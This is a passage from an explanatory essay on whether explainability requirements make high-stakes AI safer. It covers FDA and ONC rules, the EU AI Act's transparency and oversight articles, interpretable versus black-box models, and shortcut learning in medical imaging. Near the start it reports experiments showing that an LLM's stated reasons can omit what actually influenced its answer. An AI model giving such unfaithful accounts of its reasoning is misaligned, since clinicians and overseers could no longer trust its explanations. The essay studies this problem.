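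The reasons the chatbot gives may not help either, because an LLM's answer can leave out what influenced it, as the experiments with planted hints showed. Links to guidelines would let the doctor check whether the diagnosis is well supported, but the FDA hasn't said whether this check would count as reviewing "the basis" of a recommendation.

### What changed in 2026, and what remains unclear

In 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a less strict version. It did not ask for public comment first, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

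*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions. In 2022, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails the third criterion as the FDA reads it, and the agency could start enforcing the rules again, so Cooley goes too far in describing it as non-device software.

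The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores, which it had said could not meet the third criterion. For example, it now says it will not require review of software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would need review if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours or used genetic data without an established connection to the recommendation.

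Developers can now describe their methods in less detail, too. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the 2022 disclosure requirements were virtually impossible to meet, and they welcome the change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. They are less comfortable with the risk scores, which could endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

Several boundaries are still unclear. Gonzalez and Newberger can't tell how far ahead a risk score must predict to avoid review. In another example, the FDA allows estimates of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, which leaves predictions between one day and three months unsettled. Lawyers at Covington note that the FDA doesn't define "time-critical" or "clinically appropriate", or explain how new kinds of data could become acceptable.

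The uncertainty is greatest for LLMs. The guidance briefly mentions AI techniques as one possible method, but Covington finds nothing in it about how the FDA will treat medical chatbots for clinicians.

The FDA returned to the subject in August 2026 with a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by what happens if its output is wrong. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't settle which functions are devices. The FDA states in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

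### What the FDA asks of devices

If a tool is a medical device, it doesn't have to let the doctor review the basis of each recommendation. Instead, the FDA regulates its safety and effectiveness, and its labelling must include the information professionals need to use it safely, including any relevant hazards and precautions.

In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators jointly published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* defines transparency as how clearly appropriate information about a device reaches the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, which is information about how the device reached a result or the basis for a decision. Health Canada's document of the same title defines logic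 the same way.

Because of the words "when available", the developer of a neural network that reads scans can follow the principles without explaining individual results, as long as users learn what the network is for and how well it works. The principles are also only recommendations.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices gives more detailed advice. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA encourages manufacturers to provide clear labelling that explains what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it. The FDA put the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance, below its first priorities.

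### The label in the health record

Many predictive tools reach American clinicians through electronic health records, and a separate federal rule has covered these tools since January 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software, issued the rule. Hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes.

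Under the rule, certified software that supplies a predictive tool must give users access to 31 facts about the tool. These "source attributes" include who developed and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users must be able to read the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label.

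The label becomes optional on 28 December 2026. From then, developers won't have to provide the 31 source attributes or carry out the risk management that the earlier rule required. ONC proposed removing the label requirement in December 2025 as part of a wider programme of deregulation. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC significantly scaled back its original plans, but the final rule still removes the label requirement.

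According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the information's main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not the doctors treating patients.

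A doctor on a night shift has little use for the name of the company that funded a risk score, but the name is useful to a committee deciding whether to buy the score. A pharmacist on that committee who learns that the developer trained the score mostly on patients under 60 could keep it out of a geriatric ward. Hospitals can demand this information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have less power to insist.

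Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the loss of federal rules when it suggests that only the discrimination rule still applies to tools outside FDA review. A developer that relies on the Cures Act exemption must still enable doctors to review the tool's recommendations, and the FDA's list overlaps with the source attributes. But the FDA doesn't check exempt software before a hospital starts using it.

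### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Europe has no equivalent exemption for software that explains its recommendations. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect problems such as drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug interaction warnings among the functions that can be exempt.

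Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions normally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. If the software uses AI, the AI Act generally classifies it as high-risk. The manufacturer can combine the paperwork for both laws, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment. The AI Act's high-risk duties for these products start on 2 August 2028, after the postponement described earlier.

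Article 13 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its "deployer" to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The deployer will usually be the hospital, so the manufacturer's instructions may reach the radiologist only through training or a local protocol.

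The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and the data it needs. For the fracture detector mentioned earlier, they might include that it is for adult wrists, that it misses one hairline crack in five, and that nobody has tested it on patients with metal plates.

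The manufacturer must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". This wording implies that some high-risk systems will have no such ability, which counts against the argument that a radiologist can't interpret an output without knowing the reasons for it.

Article 14 deals with the people who oversee the system. The manufacturer must supply it in a way that enables them, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

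- understand its abilities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
- ignore or override its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it safely

Another article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even with excellent explanations, a hospital would break that rule if it gave a junior doctor the fracture detector but told her never to contradict it.

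The FDA uses the risk of automation bias to decide which software can avoid device regulation. The EU's Article 14 instead allows an urgent sepsis alarm to go on sale but requires its manufacturer to help clinicians stay aware that they may trust it too much. The article doesn't specify how. A general warning in the manual might make staff aware of the problem, but in the experiments with flat prices, a note about the particular flat that was unusual was what helped. The closest equivalent for a sepsis alarm would be a message that today's blood result is missing.

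None of these American or European texts requires SHAP, heat maps, counterfactuals or any other technique. A developer can use a points score, a guideline with the patient's results beside it, or an attribution chart. This flexibility is sensible, since the methods change quickly and suit different tasks. But a doctor may therefore receive instructions that accurately describe the fracture detector's overall performance and still have no explanation of why it found no fracture in the wrist on her screen.

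## Do explainability requirements make high-stakes AI safer?

It isn't clear that explanations help a doctor who already knows a fracture detector's error rate. Some researchers think hospitals shouldn't use software that doctors can't understand if something simpler would be adequate. Others think patients' safety depends on good testing and that explanations of individual results are a distraction. Some people also think patients and applicants deserve reasons even if the reasons make nobody safer.

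### Using a model people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models. One of her main examples is COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, an algorithm produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for only three groups:

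- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

On that county's data, the short list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

Rudin also thinks complicated scores leave more room for mistakes. If clerks have a 1 percent chance of entering each of 130 answers wrongly, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge could check the three rules above in a few seconds and see that they ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it.

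She suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would make any organisation that introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin's claim that interpretable models often lose no accuracy is mainly about tables with meaningful columns, such as age, blood pressure or missed payments. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

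Much of the recent work on tables concerns additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(temperature) + …

A doctor can look at the curve for age and see where the risk starts to climb. Additive models are weaker at capturing the effects of combined inputs. In the invented hospital model, fever and low blood pressure together added 50 points of risk, whereas adding their separate effects would give 30. Developers can add terms for particular pairs of inputs, but each one makes the model harder to read. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy where complicated combinations dominate.

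Results on credit data fit Rudin's argument less well. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), Baesens, Goethals and colleagues compared 33 methods of predicting default on 14 sets of loan data. The best was TabPFN-3, a large black-box neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, with an average AUC of 0.764. CatBoost, another black box, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.750.

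Logistic regression, a weighted sum that lenders have long used as a reference model, did worse in a further test on six of the data sets. When 15 percent of borrowers defaulted, its AUC was 0.716, compared with 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.783 for TabPFN-3. Given 100 pairs, each with one borrower who would default and one who would repay, logistic regression would rank about 72 correctly and TabPFN-3 about 78, a difference that would matter to lenders and to the applicants they misjudged.

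The simple model, logistic regression, had one advantage. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. Logistic regression's average error was only 0.08 points, although errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average. A lender can correct this kind of bias afterwards if it checks for it.

Logistic regression is also just one interpretable model, and often not the best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that none was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions. The study didn't test black boxes, but it describes an earlier comparison of additive models, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), as strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability.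 A developer who has found one interpretable model inaccurate hasn't shown that the job needs a black box. Trying several takes time, though, and Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to search for very compact models take much longer to train.

Some newer systems are partly interpretable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of a network like TabPFN so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of known cases. The modified network performed about as well as the opaque versions on 55 data sets. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses an opaque network to find similar cases and help fit a simple rule. A doctor could see which earlier patients or which inputs counted most, but couldn't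 follow how the network calculated how similar two patients were.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, conclude that machine learning hasn't consistently beaten well-designed statistical models at predicting medical risk. So for tabular data, the accuracy lost by using a readable model ranges from none to a worrying amount, and developers have to measure it each time.

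No short points score yet works on images or free text, such as the pixels of an X-ray or a typed question about chest pain. Even the concept model for knee X-rays makes only the last step readable. Rudin's stricter rule would therefore remove some credit and risk scores but leave nearly all imaging software and every chatbot in place. It would also start arguments about whether 0.716 and 0.783 count as equal. The milder rule looks more workable because it only makes the gap public and lets hospitals, regulators and customers argue about whether the gap justifies using a black-box model.

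### Testing software like a drug

The philosopher Alex John London's comparison between AI and drugs, mentioned earlier in connection with consent, is also an argument about safety. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. But treatments based on convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from women with cancer because, in theory, this would stop the cancer returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

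London wants regulators to limit each AI system to the tasks at which it has proved accurate, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and hospitals to keep checking it afterwards. He thinks a general preference for readable models would lead to more deaths. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have cancer, and a readable model finds 900 of them while an opaque one finds 930. Using the readable model would mean missing 30 more cancers.

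Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a related argument in 2021. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, explanations can help describe how a model behaves in general but aren't useful for making decisions about individual patients. Doctors often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, so they fall back on intuition.

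Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mostly a problem with images, where a heat map doesn't show what the network recognised. A glucose value in a health record has a plain meaning, and a doctor can consider whether it is sensible to rely on it. That is true, but the medical students in Wuhan also read reasons in plain language, and those reasons made them follow wrong advice more often.

Cinà and colleagues also reject the choice between testing a model and explaining it, since a hospital can demand both. They point out that trials are slow and expensive, often leave out the kinds of patients doctors actually see, and produce results that go out of date. Explanations can let developers discard an implausible model before they test it on anyone.

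The drug comparison has a further weakness. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, and patients' bodies are fairly similar from one city to the next. But a network that reads X-rays may depend on how one hospital's machines label the images, and its supplier can change the network soon after it is tested. London recommends testing in many places and continuing to monitor, which seems right, but it means that evidence for an AI system goes out of date sooner than evidence for a drug.

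People who distrust post hoc explanations don't all draw Rudin's conclusion. Boris Babic and colleagues, who called such explanations "fool's gold", wrote that developers keep the black box behind them "because it is typically the most accurate one", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Anyone who believes that will end up closer to London's position. This part of the dispute therefore depends largely on whether the black box is in fact more accurate, and the answer is different for tabular loan data and chest X-rays.

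### Reasons people deserve anyway

We expect a court to give reasons when it convicts someone, and we'd still expect it to if a study showed that judges who give reasons are no more accurate. Vredenburgh's argument about self-advocacy is similar, because it doesn't depend on whether giving reasons improves decisions on average.

Trials that find no gain in accuracy can't refute this view, but the view isn't evidence that explanations make AI safer, and it holds only if the explanations are true. Rudin describes how an explanation based on a second model can be false. COMPAS may never use a defendant's race, but age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data she has seen. A man whose score is explained using a simple model built to imitate COMPAS could therefore be told that he was rated a high risk because he is black. That reason could be false even if the simple model predicts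 COMPAS's scores well.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an approximate explanation, which doesn't reproduce the system's reasoning, can still help clinicians justify decisions they made with the system's advice. Such an explanation doesn't help the defendant above, who wants to know what the program did.

Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests at all. If they are right, a hospital could meet a technical definition of explainability and still not give patients what they deserve.

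Blackman reviewed arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That seems about right, because a doctor who decides with help from software can give the patient her own reasons, while no one can do that when the software decides alone.

### Do explanations reveal dangerous defects?

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model was a list of rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death. As Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, patients with asthma went straight to intensive care, and the extra care made them less likely to die. The researchers decided not to use the network because it had probably learned the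 same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

Ordinary testing could easily have missed this. Suppose 20 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if sent home, but intensive care lowers that to 5 percent, compared with 10 percent for other patients. A model that gives asthma patients a 5 percent risk will look accurate on the records of every hospital that gives them intensive care. If a hospital instead sent them home because the model rated them low-risk, four times as many would die.

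London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care. I think he's right about where the mistake lies, but somebody still had to notice it, and in this case they noticed by reading a rule.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) found a similar problem in networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The training images of infected and uninfected people came largely from different sources, so a network could score well by recognising the source. DeGrave's team used heat maps and a second network that redrew X-rays to look more or less infected, and found that the detectors relied on things like the letters that mark left and right. The detectors' accuracy fell sharply at other hospitals.

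In this case, a test at a new hospital revealed the failure, and the explanations mainly showed its cause. But DeGrave and colleagues warned that such a test won't always catch a shortcut, because the shortcut may work just as well at the new hospital. Rudin mentions an X-ray network that responded to the word "portable" on the image. Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word would still predict illness at any hospital that prints it.

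In both cases the researchers had some idea of where to look. But Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on signals planted in pictures, then tested whether three types of post hoc explanation would reveal this to someone who didn't know what the signal was. The explanations did badly, especially when the signal, such as a blurred background, wasn't in a particular spot that a heat map could colour. Some also pointed to a planted signal when the network wasn't using it.

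Newer results don't change this conclusion much. In the 2026 tests by Chapagai and colleagues, heat maps were a poor guide to false alarms at new hospitals. Orgad and colleagues cite developers who used such methods to find mislabelled training data or remove hidden faults, but say these successes are a relatively small share of the research.

Developers have a much better chance than clinicians of spotting a model's flaws in heat maps. Suppose one heat map in 20 highlights the word "portable" on the scan. A developer who looks through 200 maps in an afternoon will see it about ten times, and can then erase the word from the images and run the network again. A doctor who reads ten scans a shift will see it about once every two shifts and will probably take it for an oddity. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians heat maps from deliberately biased models, the maps didn't clearly protect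 them from the models' errors.

Orgad and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues both point out that a doctor's confusion can still be useful to engineers if she has a way to report it. But the strongest case for explanations as a safety measure is for inspecting a model before release, by people who have the time, access and permission to try to break it. Requiring that doctors be shown explanations doesn't guarantee that anyone has done this inspection.

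### What the public would give up

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days questioning experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, the jurors voted for one of three systems.

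| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One juror said of the kidney scenario, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the other two scenarios, jurors gave more weight to letting people learn from a decision and to finding bias in the system.

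The researchers set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems. This matters most for criminal justice, where Rudin's three rules were as accurate as COMPAS. The 15 jurors who accepted a less accurate system in return for a full explanation may not have needed to give up any accuracy.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. In samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons chosen to represent their countries, participants rated the importance of being able to understand an AI system at about 3.7 out of 5 on average, across 20 uses. In an earlier sample of 170 Americans, the typical rating was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI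 that only advised.

People wanted explanations most when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, but when they had to choose between explanations and accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same conditions. The jurors also put accuracy first in the stroke and kidney scenarios, but not in criminal justice, where the stakes are high too. Five days of discussion may have made them think harder about bias, or the difference may come from the scenarios. Both projects took place before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about people who now ask AI for reasons every day.

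Neither result supports a single rule for every field. A law that made hospitals give up accuracy for explanations would go against what most of these people wanted, but most jurors did want explanations considered in sentencing.

### What the rules lead companies and hospitals to do

In the United States, software can avoid regulation as a medical device partly by letting doctors review the basis of its advice. A developer can in effect replace the FDA's check with one by each doctor, and the experiments that gave doctors wrong advice suggest that they often miss the errors.

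The exemption makes sense for a tool whose advice a doctor can trace to a guideline in a minute. It doesn't cover scans or emergencies, and fully reviewing every guideline calculator would cost a lot and prevent few injuries. Cooley also lists software that lacks verification and validation among the products that the FDA still treats as devices. The exemption is harder to justify for statistical models that a doctor knows only from a summary, so the FDA could ask their developers to show that doctors catch planted errors.

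Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported before the final vote that postponing the EU's high-risk duties while exempting older systems could lead companies to rush systems to market before the duties apply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called the arrangement "a loophole". The final law kept the exemption for older systems that remain unchanged, so a company that sells a hiring tool in 2027 could have a reason not to improve it in 2029, because changing it could end the exemption. Supporters of the delay argue that companies and regulators need time to prepare. Medical devices must still meet separate device rules, whenever they go on sale.

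Rules on human oversight can also shift blame to the wrong person. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist one minute per scan to confirm the software's findings. If she misses the software's mistakes, she will be on record as the qualified human who approved them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

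The AI Act requires hospitals to give overseers the authority to override the system. Overseers can also use facts the software never received, such as what the patient said on the way in. But they need enough time to use that authority. Inspectors could insert known errors into a radiologist's work and count how many she catches. If she catches hardly any, the hospital should have to change the job before anyone blames her.

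Companies can also meet a duty to explain with text that nobody understands. Rudin objected in 2018 that European law seemed to require an explanation but didn't make clear that it had to be accurate or complete. The Court of Justice has since narrowed that gap in the Dun & Bradstreet case, but enforcement still depends largely on people complaining, as CK did for years over a €10 phone contract.

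Even so, an explanation that most people ignore can protect them. If a mistake in a lender's score affects 10,000 applicants, just one of them can expose it by reading the letter explaining the decision carefully, or by showing it to a lawyer or journalist. The lender also has to find out what its own software does in order to write the letter.

### How explanations compare with other safeguards

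Explanations are one of several safeguards, each good at catching different mistakes. The table gives a judgement, rather than a measurement, of whether each safeguard would catch the mistake in the cases of the asthma model, the X-ray network that responds to the word "portable", and the earlier borrower whom a bank has confused with her sister.

| Safeguard | Asthma model | "Portable" network | Confused borrower |
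|---|---|---|---|
| Developers inspect the model | Yes, if they can read it | Sometimes | No |
| Tests on records from elsewhere | Not if other hospitals treat asthma the same way | Only if other hospitals label scans differently | No |
| A trial with real decisions | Yes, but some patients may come to harm first | Only if it includes suitable hospitals | No, because one mix-up barely affects the average |
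| Monitoring after release | Yes, if hospitals follow the patients they send home | Yes, if new equipment makes accuracy drop | Rarely |
| Error reports from staff | Perhaps, after several deaths | Perhaps, if staff spot a pattern | If a clerk notices |
| Reasons and a right to appeal | Perhaps, if a patient questions the reason | Hardly ever | Yes |

Trials and monitoring are the best protection against a model that is wrong about a whole group of patients. Baydili and colleagues recommend both, along with tests at independent hospitals and separate results for different groups. These are also the safeguards hospitals are most likely to skimp on, because they cost money every year and may reveal problems.

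Reasons and appeals work much better for mistakes about one person, such as the borrower. She needs both, because with reasons alone she would know about a mistake but couldn't correct it.

Appeals can also protect other people if someone tracks why they succeed. When the Australian fruit picker shows that the welfare office wrongly averaged her income, the office can correct her file and keep sending the same demand to other seasonal workers. If it had to record the reasons for successful appeals and report the figures to a regulator, it would find it much harder to treat a repeated mistake as a one-off.
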